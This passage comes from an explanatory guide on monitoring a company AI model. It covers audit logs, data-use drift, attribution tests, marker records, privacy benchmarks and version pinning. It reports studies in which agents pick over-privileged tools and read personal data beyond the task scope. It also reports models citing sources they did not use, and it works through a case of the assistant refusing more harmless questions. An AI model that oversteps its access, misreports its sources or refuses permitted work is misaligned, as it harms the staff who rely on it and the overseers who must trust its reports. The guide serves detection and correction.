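Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is feasible. It hooks into common software for training and serving models, and a checking tool reports the first record where the chain fails. The first event uses the fixed value "GENESIS" in place of a previous fingerprint. They say that replaying the chain confirms nobody has shortened the log. However, replaying it would not reveal that records were missing from the end without an outside copy of the latest fingerprint.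 They suggest outside timestamping as a stronger option.

The paper works through two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a program that drafts clinical notes. It reports no measurements of speed, no attempts to attack the log and no trials with auditors. In the bank's case, a customer complains about unsuitable advice months after deployment. Investigators could look up which model, prompt template and settings were in use at the time, and who had approved them. The trail records the order of events but not their causes, so investigators would still have to find out why the customer got that advice.

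For the company assistant, this design would complement the access log but not replace it. The library's component for live requests records the web address, fingerprints of the request and response, the response time and an optional short preview. After the parental-leave question, it would record that someone had sent a request, but not which handbook passages the assistant had read. The library's record of configuration changes would be more useful. If the assistant began to read salary files on a Tuesday and the record listed a new search setting on Monday evening, an investigator could start by checking that setting.

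### Retrieved, used and learned

An access log shows that a passage reached the model, but not whether it influenced the answer. Citations do not reliably show this either. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, whose sources support the statement, from faithful ones, whose sources the answer depended on. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model may answer from its training and then cite a document that merely looks plausible.

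Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. A model with 7 billion parameters answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot of a Batman television episode, although the article was still available.

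The citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of the statements in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in one based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search and answer correctly showed no clear improvement. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the altered passage did contain part of the answer. The test shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but not that the model had ignored the passage it first cited.

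An investigator can test whether a passage affected an answer by replaying the request with the passage altered. If she changes "ten days" to "eleven days" in a copy of the handbook passage and the assistant answers "eleven" in nearly all of 20 runs, the passage determines the number. Removing the passage instead can mislead her. If the old and new handbooks both say "ten days", removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, even though the answer may depend on having at least one of them. To replay the request, she needs the original prompt and settings, and the provider must still offer the same model version.

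Retrieval is usually the event that matters for monitoring data use. If the system adds a salary file to the prompt for a question about job grades, it has read that file and may have sent it to an outside provider, even if the file didn't affect the answer.

Data learned in training leaves no entry in an access log when the model later draws on it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's weights do not link back to the training data by default. If an assistant's answer is "ten days" and the log shows no retrieved passage, the assistant may have taken the figure from training, from the conversation or from an unlogged memory, or it may have guessed. If the company had its model fine-tuned on old HR emails, the access log cannot show which of them the model now draws on. The company needs a separate record of the datasets in each training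 run, such as the dataset and training events that Ojewale and colleagues propose, though this record would show only what the model could have learned.

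## Using access logs to find changes in data use

An access log can reveal a change in data use only if it contains nearly all the reads, so the company should check how complete the log is before interpreting any trend.

### Matching reads to requests

Suppose the file server and payroll database recorded 12,400 reads by the assistant's accounts in one week. For 12,090 of them, the harness's traces contain a request with the same number. The other 310 reads, or 2.5%, match no request. Sorting them by cause might give this result:

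| Reads | Cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | The nightly job that refreshes the document index | The job has its own identity and a fixed schedule |
| 75 | Automatic retries that lose the request number | A matched read of the same record took place seconds earlier |
| 50 | Traces that reached the log late | They match when the company repeats the comparison two days later |
| 32 | A payroll tool that does not pass the number on | All come from one tool, and the user and time fit a request |
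| 13 | Unexplained | – |

Someone has to check each of the 13 unexplained reads to find out which file was read, from which account and machine, and at what time. An administrator may have used the assistant's account manually, the assistant may have run a shell command that bypassed the gateway, or someone may have stolen the account's password. If the 13 reads were of salary files, they would matter more than 140 reads by the indexing job.

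Some mismatches come from the logging service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its documentation that access records for its file storage usually arrive within a few hours but may arrive much later, twice or never. The company should therefore wait a few days, remove duplicates and compare the file server's records with the traces in both directions. If the server lost a random half of its records, the share of the remaining records with no match in the traces would still be 2.5%. Only the reverse comparison, which checks the traces for reads missing from the server's records, would reveal the loss.

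The unmatched share is worth tracking every week. A rise from 2.5% to 4% would add 186 unmatched reads, and would mean either that a component had stopped passing on request numbers or that something was reading data outside the assistant. Either problem would distort every other measure, because reads without a request number drop out of any count per request. If the 12,400 reads were independent, chance would move the share by only about 0.14 points, but one repeated job can add hundreds of reads at once, so the company should take the normal range from past weeks.

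### Measures of data-use drift

| Measure | Example | What can change it harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Sources read per task type | Leave questions use the handbook and the leave balance | Someone splits one handbook into three files |
| First reads of a new source | Four folders that the assistant had never opened | A new assistant has many first reads, an old one few |
| Documents per request | An average of 3.1 | A new setting for how many passages the search returns |
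| Sensitive records per answer | An average of 0.02, with a maximum of 3 | Someone labels old files as sensitive |
| Permissions granted but unused | The account can open 40 folders and has opened 12 this year | Some folders serve a task that comes up once a year |
| Reads that do not fit the stated purpose | A salary file read for a question about parking | The classifier assigns the wrong topic |

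Averages can hide the most important reads. With 17,000 answers a month, one answer that draws on 20 salary records would raise the average number of salary records per answer only from 0.020 to 0.021, so the company should also watch the maximum for a single answer. Unused permissions matter because a fault or an attack could put them to use.

Lists of sources vary a good deal even when nothing has changed. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put the same questions repeatedly to four AI search services and compared the websites cited in the answers. They measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of sites cited in both by the number cited in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.32 to 0.43 for repeats within 24 hours and 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next, so nearly all the daily turnover was noise. A company's own index is far smaller than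 the web and probably gives steadier results. The company still has to measure the overlap between repeats on one day before it treats a new list of sources as drift.

Schulte and colleagues also calculated how many repeated runs are needed to estimate how often an answer mentions a given brand. They report a standard error below 0.10 after seven runs, but they drew those seven from a pool of only ten, which they acknowledge makes the error look smaller. A single run had a standard error of 0.37, so getting below 0.10 would take about 14 independent runs (0.37/√14 ≈ 0.099). The same arithmetic applies to estimating how often a question leads the assistant to a particular folder.

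Fit with purpose is the hardest of the six to measure. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) addresses a similar problem in a hospital, where the log records that a doctor opened a patient's record but not why. The paper's software searches the rest of the database for a connection between the doctor and the patient, such as an appointment with that doctor or a colleague. It explained over 94% of about 4.5 million accesses. The remainder, up to 270,000, was still far too many to read, but it was a much smaller set to search for misuse.

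The assistant's read of a personnel file might count as explained if the person asking is the employee concerned, her manager or an HR officer with an open case. Fabbri and LeFevre list an earlier access by the same user as a possible explanation, but that rule would count every improper read after the first as explained. More elaborate anomaly detectors exist for health records, but *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers rarely test them on real audit logs. It also finds little work on separate baselines for each role, which would matter for the assistant because an HR officer and a salesperson have very different reasons to open a file.

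### A rise in reads of personnel files

The company's staff send the assistant 4,000 requests a week. Over eight weeks, the share of requests that lead it to read a personnel file rises from 0.2% to 1.1%, while its score on the behavioural test stays level:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a personnel-file read | 8 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 26 | 31 | 38 | 44 |
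| Share of all requests | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

If the long-run average is 8 requests a week, chance alone would produce 19 or more in fewer than one week in a thousand. A CUSUM chart with the usual settings would also raise an alarm in week 4. Both calculations assume that the requests are independent, which isn't true if one person sends twenty of them.

| | Explanation | Evidence for it |
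|---|---|---|
| Innocent | The annual pay review brings more HR questions | The share of HR questions has risen, but the rate of personnel-file reads within each topic and role has not |
| Innocent | Someone has relabelled ordinary documents as personnel files | The document numbers are old and only the labels are new |
| Innocent | Logging has improved | Unmatched reads have fallen by the same number, and the file server's own total is unchanged |
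| Innocent | The company has approved a new feature for managers | The reads begin on the release date and come only from managers |
| Worrying | A permission has become too wide | The permission field names a new rule, and the readers include people outside HR |
| Worrying | The search returns irrelevant files | Old questions, sent again, now return personnel files |
| Worrying | The assistant has switched to a broader tool | The settings of the tool calls have changed, often after a narrower tool failed |
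| Worrying | Someone is looking up colleagues | A few users account for most of the reads, across many different files |

Experiments support the explanation that the assistant has switched tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly choose a tool with more access than the task needs, and do so more often after a narrower tool temporarily fails. A payroll lookup that starts to time out could therefore increase reads of sensitive data even if nobody has changed the assistant. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 544 scenarios and eight models, added each tool's level of access to its description. This reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, although on most models it mainly delayed the switch until the standard tools had failed.

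In the example, the investigator first splits the requests by role and topic. HR staff account for 8 of the requests with a personnel-file read in week 1 and 9 in week 8. The remaining 35 in week 8 come from staff outside HR asking about pay or job grades. There were about 200 such questions in each week, so the mix of questions has not changed, but the share that leads to a personnel-file read rose from 0 to 17.5%. The 35 requests come from 31 people, which makes deliberate snooping unlikely.

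The permission field shows that all 35 reads were allowed under the rule "all staff", which in week 1 did not cover the folder of performance reviews. An administrator opened that folder to everyone at the start of week 2, and the indexing job has added its files in nightly batches since then. One permission change therefore produced a smooth eight-week rise. The answers stayed correct because the results still included the handbook passage on job grades alongside the reviews.

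### Testing whether a document influenced an answer

The assistant should not have read the reviews for these questions, whatever it did with them. The company still needs to know whether their contents affected what it told the 31 employees. Searching the answers for names and phrases from the reviews finds direct copying. To look for subtler effects, the investigator can remove a document and run the request again:

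1. She replays the original request with the stored prompt, passages and settings. She does not repeat the search, which might return different files.
2. She counts how often the statement in question appears, for example "grade 6 staff seldom get promoted within two years".
3. She removes one document, leaves everything else alone and runs the request the same number of times.
4. As a control, she removes a document that has nothing to do with the statement, since a shorter prompt can change an answer by itself.

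The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. With 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the formula for comparing two independent samples of test items gives these figures:

| Statement appears with the document | Without it | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 90% | 80% | 196 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, so 20 to 25 runs are safer than 17. If she tests five documents and divides the 5% among them, the number of runs needed rises from 17 to 25.

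The effect of removing a document also depends on what replaces it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model instructed to answer only from the supplied passages. When the researchers replaced these with true but irrelevant ones, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages, it answered 83.7% correctly, about six percentage points better than with the normal search results. The test without passages needed a different instruction, so the results with and without passages are not strictly comparable. An investigator who changes both the instruction and the documents cannot tell which change affected the answer.

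#### How reliable source attribution is

*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) defines a document's influence as how much the probability of the exact answer falls when the document is removed. Measuring this takes fewer runs but requires access to the model's probabilities. The paper warns against using similarity between the answer and the document instead, because both resemble the question and so resemble each other. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that when a document overlaps with the training data, the model's output looks the same whether it used the document or recalled what it learned in training.

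Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory. They changed a value, usually a year, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked again. A model that still gave the original value had relied on memory rather than the passages. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. The rate depends on the size of the edit. For one model, it was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

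They then used these results to check other attribution methods, scoring each by its AUC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a claim from memory above a claim from the passages. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of passages, scored 0.51 on the only model they tested it with, about the same as guessing. Removing passages works badly partly because a model may not need the removed passage, as with the two handbooks that both say "ten days". The best methods compared the probability of the disputed word with and without any passages. They averaged 0.79, but at most 45% of the claims these methods flagged really came from memory.

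This is less of a problem for personnel files than for the public facts in that study. Unless the company has trained the model on its own records, any detail from an employee's review must have come from retrieval, the conversation or the assistant's stored memory. Changing a detail and rerunning the request, as with the number of leave days, is then a fairly clean test. The edit has to cover every copy of the detail, including those in titles. Abbas and colleagues at first left titles unchanged, which roughly doubled their rates. Larger models may also detect the edit. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer included both values and an objection to the source.

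Other methods rank all the documents at once. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, generate many answers from each document alone and from all of them together, then compare how widely the meanings vary. They planted a false document among five and examined 3,000 wrong answers. Their score ranked the planted document first in 86% of cases. Asking the model which document it had used was right in 73% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, so the calculation gained only a few points. In one line of their results, the planted document ranks first more often than it ranks in the top two, which is impossible. The test was fairly easy, because a false document that changes the answer stands out more than one of several that agree.

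Shapley values, a method from game theory, average a document's effect over every possible combination of the other documents. Five documents have 32 combinations, and ten have 1,024, which would take more than 20,000 requests if each were run 20 times. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) adds that the calculation assumes the documents are independent, although documents retrieved for the same question usually overlap.

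Asking a model whether its answer came from a document or from its own knowledge takes little effort. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer a question, then removed or replaced the document before asking about the answer's source. In the main experiment, the reply never changed. When they instead transplanted the stored intermediate calculations for the question and answer from another run, the reply always followed the transplant. This suggests that the models were drawing on a trace of the earlier calculation rather than just checking the document again. That trace may show only that a relevant document was available, and Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such replies are generally accurate. An investigator can use the replies to choose which document to test first.

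### Marker records

A marker record, also called a honeytoken or canary, is an invented record that no legitimate task should read. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four classic kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and login details. The company might add an invented employee to the personnel system and a fictional review to the folder of reviews. Nobody has a reason to ask about this person, so a single read justifies an investigation, even without a baseline or statistical analysis.

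A few routine programs will still read the markers, including backups, virus scanners and the indexing job. The company can exempt them by identity, but it should keep the indexing alarm for folders that the assistant must never index. In the example, a marker among the performance reviews would have raised that alarm the night the job read it, weeks before the trend was clear. An HR officer who requests a complete staff list will also retrieve the invented employee, so these requests are another exception.

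The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. If 5 of 1,000 files are markers, an assistant that reads 36 files at random has only a 17% chance of reading one (1 − 0.995³⁶). With 50 markers, the chance is 84%. Real searches don't pick files at random, so markers must resemble the files that staff questions are likely to retrieve. The company also has to keep its list of markers out of the index, or a harmless question may lead the assistant to the markers.

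Markers can help detect copies that leave the company's systems. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes marking sensitive documents with a hidden signal that an AI service can detect before its model processes the text. The company's access log cannot record an employee pasting a file into an outside chatbot. The signal would make this detectable, but only if the chatbot service checks for it.

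### Tests that follow data through the system

Drift measures cannot reveal over-reading that was present from the first day, as may have happened with Copilot, but a test with a defined scope can. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,182 tasks and specifies in advance which data each one needs. An item is within scope only if the agent cannot complete the task without it. For example, a task might need two laboratory values, and the agent could request just those or the patient's whole record.

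With no attacker involved, the ten agents read personal data outside the scope in 7% to 52% of tasks. The lowest rate came from a small model that completed only 54% of its tasks, and agents that completed more tasks generally had higher rates. Telling agents to avoid unnecessary data lowered the rate by 4 to 13 percentage points in the five models tested, but more than half of the over-reading remained. Confidentiality warnings inside the data did not reliably stop agents from disclosing it later. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend limits outside the model, such as tools that return only approved fields. The models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, so the method is more useful to a company today than the rates.

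*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) checked the user's instruction, the tool query, the tool's response and the final message for privacy violations. Across seven models, 82% to 94% of scenarios had a violation at some stage, but only 24% to 40% had one in the final message. Tools that returned too much information were a major cause. These rates partly reflect the study's design, because the researchers placed sensitive items where a careless agent would find them, and some violations were already in the user's instruction. The study used only 62 scenarios, all about one fictional user. The rates also depend on the grader. For GPT-4.1, a model grader found violations before the final message in 92% of scenarios, while a keyword search found them in 61%.

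*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) tests whether agents send private facts only to the tools that need them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) found no test that follows data through a database, document search, tools, memory and messages between agents under one stated policy. An assistant could pass a separate test of each part and still copy a salary from the database into memory, then send it to another agent a month later.

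A company can build such a test for its own assistant. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, suggests giving a test agent one narrow task, such as summarising a contract in a named folder, and placing invented records in neighbouring folders that the user has permission to open but did not include in the task. The agent passes if it asks before going beyond the named folder and the log shows no read outside it. In another of Kota's tests, the tester puts a harmless instruction in a public document and a marker in a private one, then asks a question that retrieves both. The marker must not appear in any answer, link or tool call. Each test needs a list of changes that require repeating it, such as a new model, index or permission rule.

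Surveys suggest that tests before release often miss faults, though the figures are rough and do not separate privacy failures from others. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports a June 2026 survey of 157 people at organisations with at least 100 staff. Half said their organisation had released an AI agent or feature that passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. In VentureBeat's October survey, which Kota cites without a sample size, 42% of those who test before release said their tests had missed failures, and about half of these had reached customers. The result, roughly 21%, is far below June's half, but it covers only respondents who test before release, and the two surveys may have asked different questions. The June respondents chose to take part, and VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* discloses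 that the company produces both the research and a conference on the subject.

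## From alarm to cause and correction

An alarm shows only that a measurement has changed. The cause may be chance, the grader, the users, the provider or the company itself, and each needs a different response. Some alarms require action before the cause is known. If the assistant has disclosed a real salary, the investigator should cut off its access to payroll records immediately, but if its answers have only become longer, it can stay in service while she looks for the cause. In both cases she should save the prompt, settings, index version and logs before attempting a repair, because the repair can destroy evidence.

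### The order of the checks

Cheap checks come first, along with those on which later ones depend:

1. Repeat the measurement on fresh samples.
2. Check the measuring tool, including the grader and the test software.
3. Compare the inputs with those of the baseline period.
4. Check the served model at its endpoint.
5. Review the company's own changes to prompts, settings, tools and documents.
6. Inspect which data the system has read.
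7. Restore the suspected parts one at a time, in a copy of the system.

Fresh samples are necessary because many alarms are false. Suppose a weekly test has a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, and a real change occurs in one week out of 20. Then only about 46% of its alarms are real. Of the alarms confirmed by a second, independent sample, 93% are real. The second sample should be larger than the first, since one of the same size would miss a fifth of the real changes.

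A grader's verdicts can vary even when its model version is fixed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two neighbouring versions of Claude Sonnet, each run repeatedly as a grader, changed their verdicts on 5.16% and 14.71% of items. The test software can change too. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's command-line program by default adds a system prompt of 17,766 characters and 30 tool descriptions to each question. A tester who uses such a program may mistake an update to it for a change in the model.

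An investigator reviewing the company's own changes can narrow the search by using a CUSUM chart to estimate when the drift began. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because a company that makes four changes a week will have made one close to almost any date.

With eight suspected changes, undoing them one at a time can take eight tests. Undoing half of them at once, then half of those still suspected, and so on, takes three if only one change is responsible. If two changes cause the fault only in combination, undoing either one removes it, and an investigator may blame whichever she undid first. Adding each change by itself to the old configuration would show that neither causes the fault alone.

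| Evidence | Likely cause | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples look normal | Chance, or a fault that has ended | Repeat the test for several days at different hours |
| The current grader also gives the stored baseline answers lower marks | Grader | People mark both sets without knowing the dates |
| Rates within each topic are steady, but the mix of topics has changed | Input drift | Replay the baseline month's requests |
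| The endpoint check raises an alarm, and questions sent straight to the model get worse answers | Provider's model or serving system | Send the questions to an earlier version or another host |
| Only one region or group of users gets worse answers | Partial release or routing fault | Send the same questions from both groups' accounts |
| The endpoint looks normal, but the full assistant has been worse since a release | Prompt, setting or tool | Restore the old one in a copy |
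| The endpoint looks normal, and the worse answers follow reads of new documents | Index or search settings | Rerun the questions without those documents |
| Old accounts get worse answers than new ones | Memory | Clear the memory in a copied account |
| Answers are steady, but reads of sensitive files are rising | Permissions, a broader tool or a curious user | Split the reads by permission rule, tool and user |

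### A case: the assistant refuses more questions

The company assistant normally refuses 3% of its 4,000 weekly requests, or 120. One week it refuses 280, or 7%, and fresh samples confirm the rise. The grader still gives old answers the same marks, the mix of topics is steady, the endpoint check finds no change and nobody has edited the prompt. But the access log shows reads from a new document collection. Two weeks earlier, the security department had added its closed investigations to the index, which quote threatening messages and phishing emails.

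That week, 800 requests retrieved at least one passage from the new collection. The assistant refused 184 of them (23%), compared with 96 of the other 3,200 (3%). The collection may not have caused the difference, because questions about threats or theft are more likely to retrieve its files, and the assistant might have refused them anyway. The provider could also have added a new safety filter, even though the endpoint check was clean. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two veterinary questions between June and August 2026, while one of the study's other measures stayed the same to three decimal places.

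The collection could plausibly cause refusals in two ways. The first is that the quoted threats may make harmless questions look dangerous. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, combined harmless questions with different mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5 7B 4.7%, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Harmless passages alone hardly raised refusals. These rates are too high to expect in an office, because most of the mixtures contained deliberately harmful text.

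Alternatively, the new files may push the useful handbook passages out of the search results. *In RAG We Trust?* tested a model that had to answer only from the supplied passages. The model correctly named Colin Kaepernick's football team when it was given no passages, but replied that it had too little information when it was given its normal search results.

To find out, the investigator draws 200 questions at random from the 800. She does not choose only refused ones, since some of those would get an answer on a second attempt by chance. She runs each question in three versions on the same day, in mixed order, so that any change at the provider affects all three equally. The results might be:

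| Passages supplied | Refusals | "I could not find this" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged, including the new files | 46 | 9 | 145 |
| New collection removed and search repeated | 6 | 8 | 186 |
| New passages replaced by neutral text of equal length | 7 | 12 | 181 |

Suppose 42 questions led to a refusal only with the new collection, and 2 only without it. If the collection made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion tests. Suppose also that neutral text took up as much space as the investigation files but caused few refusals. The files' content is then responsible. If the neutral text had instead produced many "could not find" replies, the loss of the displaced handbook passages would have been the better explanation.

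The test shows that the current refusals depend on the collection. A stricter filter at the provider could still have made the model more sensitive to those files, and checking that would require an earlier version of the model. Removing the files from these searches fixes the problem either way.

### Choosing a correction

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Fast if the company has kept the old prompt, index or model version | Also removes improvements; cannot recall answers already sent |
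| Pin a version | Stops a moving name from switching models again | Does not cover the serving system and ends when the model retires |
| Narrow permissions | Stops improper reads whatever the model does | May remove documents that some tasks need |
| Add human review | Keeps the service running when mistakes are costly and reviewers can recognise them | At two minutes each, 4,000 answers take 133 hours a week |
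| Suspend the system or one function | Stops harm while the cause is unknown | Staff lose the service and may turn to unapproved tools |
| Accept the change and reset the baseline | Suits a change that is harmless or that the company wanted | Later tests treat the changed behaviour as normal |

In the refusal case, narrowing permissions is the best choice. Only the security team needs the investigation files, so the company can exclude them from everyone else's searches. This fixes the refusals and keeps the files out of 800 requests a week that don't need them. Rolling back the whole index would also undo two weeks of handbook corrections. After the repair, the investigator should check that refusals in live traffic return to about 3%.

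### Why the original baseline must stay

Resetting the baseline at every update can hide a large decline, just as quarterly resets can in live traffic. Suppose the company approves any update that lowers accuracy by less than one point from the previous version. Eight updates that each lower accuracy by 0.8 points would all pass, and accuracy would fall from 90% to 83.6%. A second rule requiring accuracy to stay within two points of the original baseline would have stopped the third update.

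Data use can drift in the same way. If someone had reset the baseline in week 8 of the personnel-file example, the alarm would have stopped while the folder of performance reviews stayed open to everyone.

When the company resets a baseline, it should keep the original answers, marking rules and access figures beside the new ones, and record who approved the reset and why. Nobody should reset a baseline to silence an alarm whose cause is still unknown.

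### Testing a change before adopting it

*Test Before You Deploy*, by Chishti and colleagues, proposes a three-part framework for deployers. A production contract lists measurable requirements for the application. A test suite groups prompts by what could go wrong. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract, and any failure blocks the update until someone reviews it. The deployer can then change the prompt or workflow, or switch to a fallback, and test again. Their example is a programming assistant whose database code must pass more than 95% of tests, with 100% correct formatting and no security violations.

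The evidence for the framework is preliminary. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models through the web interface. Database and authentication code was mostly stable, but responses to tasks with structured output changed more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. These results show that replacing one model with another can break an application, but not how often a gate would stop a bad update or block a good one.

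They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. With 25 items, a gate that requires more than 95% correct has about a 27% chance of passing a model whose true accuracy is 90%, and about a 9% chance of blocking one whose true accuracy is 98%. If each answer has a 0.5% chance of a formatting error, a 50-item test that requires perfect formatting fails a perfectly stable system 22% of the time.

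Testing by category is still sensible, because an update can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates and found no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that reliably predicted which answers would get worse. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. If each version refuses 30 of 1,000 questions but only 10 questions are refused by both, the refusal rate is unchanged while 40 outcomes (4%) differ, and people can inspect those 40 questions. The measure misses an answer that changes from "ten days" to "twelve days", so accuracy must be tested too. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh questions as well as the permanent set.

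A gate that checks only one measure can approve a harmful change. *Auditing a Moving Target* asked models to decide whether to invest in start-ups and how much. When DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities, it gave them about €30,400 more than other founders. Its successor gave them €9,400 more. A test of the amounts would have shown an improvement, even though the gap in how often the two groups received any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points.

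A gate works only if the company learns of a change in time to delay it. It suits new prompts, document collections and model versions. It would have caught the refusal case if someone had run the test questions on a copy of the new index. It cannot block an update that a provider makes without changing the model's name, so the company should also run the gate's tests on a schedule.

An update that passes can go first to a small group of users chosen at random. If 5% of the assistant's 4,000 weekly requests go to the new version, detecting a rise in refusals from 3% to 7% takes about 330 requests in that group, or less than two weeks. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% takes about 3,100 requests, or nearly four months. Staged release therefore limits the damage from large faults, but detecting small ones requires the full set of test items.

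### How far version pinning helps

Pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model instead of using a name whose underlying version can change. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes the failure to pin as a coding fault and advises developers to change versions only through a controlled process. Abraham and Bucknall found that only five of the nine providers they studied document names that customers can pin. A version number in a name doesn't guarantee a fixed version. Google announced in its changelog on 8 October 2026 that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash.

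A pinned model's behaviour can also change, because providers may alter the serving system around it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under the same model ID. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August. With reasoning off, the order of the answer options had roughly half as much influence in August as in June. That estimate rests on only 11 groups of questions, but the complete loss of reasoning at the low setting is hard to attribute to chance. The study could not identify the cause and found no announcement of a change.

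*Auditing a Moving Target* tested a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 twice, a year apart, with 5,400 requests each time. The overall pattern of nine biases had changed (p = 0.005), although no single bias had changed significantly under the strictest test. This evidence is weaker because the 2025 responses do not record which model produced them.

Pinning also ends when the provider retires the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave three months for GPT-4.1, which will shut down on 14 January 2027. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days, according to its *Model deprecations*. It announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and retired it on 30 November. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate. *Auditing a Moving Target* found no standard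 contract that guarantees a stable model, so these notice periods are policies that providers can change.

Pinning is still worth doing because it means that many changes come with a date instead of unannounced. During the notice period, the company can run the old and new versions on the same day and collect extra baseline answers from the old one. OpenAI's interface includes a field with each model's shutdown date, which a program can check.

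Providers can also remove the settings and tools needed to repeat a test. The 21 October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects the temperature setting, and OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026. A company should therefore keep its test items, answers and marking rules outside the provider's platform.

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can keep the same weights indefinitely, but it must maintain the serving software. *Ekka* (2026) studied 70 reports of silent errors in such software. In 43.8% of them, the text looked plausible but scores on standard tests had fallen. Companies that host their own models should put upgrades of this software through the same checks as a new model.

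### Who owns the alarm, and how often to check

Rao and colleagues list who should monitor and how often as open questions. For the company assistant, one named person, with a deputy for absences, should receive every alarm and have the authority to suspend the assistant without waiting for a meeting. Otherwise the prompt's editors, the IT administrators and the document owners can each assume someone else is dealing with an alarm. Alarms about data access should also go to whoever is responsible for the data, since the assistant's team may not know who is entitled to read a file. Someone who did not make the change that prompted a baseline reset should approve the reset. The person who receives the alarms should record when each one arrived, because legal reporting deadlines may depend on it.

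Retirement notices should go to the same person. *Auditing a Moving Target* recommends a new audit after each retirement notice, redirect or changed fingerprint. The fingerprint changes too often to be a good trigger, so a lightweight endpoint check is a better way to decide when to run the full test.

How often to test depends on the harm a fault can do before the company finds it. Suppose a fault makes 3% of the assistant's answers wrong, or 120 a week, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. On average, the company finds the fault after three-quarters of the interval between tests. That means about 390 wrong answers with monthly tests, 90 with weekly tests and 13 with daily tests. Moving from weekly to daily tests therefore prevents about 77 wrong answers per fault. If correcting each one takes five minutes, this saves about six hours of work, which hardly justifies sending 1,770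 test questions every day. Preventing those errors would matter far more if the answers concerned doses of medicine.

| Risk | Example | Endpoint check | Behavioural test | Access log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Summaries that readers can compare with the original | Daily | Full set every three months | Weekly |
| Medium | The company assistant | Hourly | Small set daily, full set monthly | Weekly, but daily for sensitive files |
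| High | An agent that changes salaries or advises on medicines | Hourly | Small set several times a day, full set weekly | Daily, with immediate alarms for forbidden reads |

Endpoint checks are frequent at every level because they use few resources. If anything reads a marker record, an alarm should go off immediately, even in a low-risk system. Before giving a system new tools or wider permissions, the company should reconsider the system's risk level.

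## Legal duties to monitor behaviour and keep records

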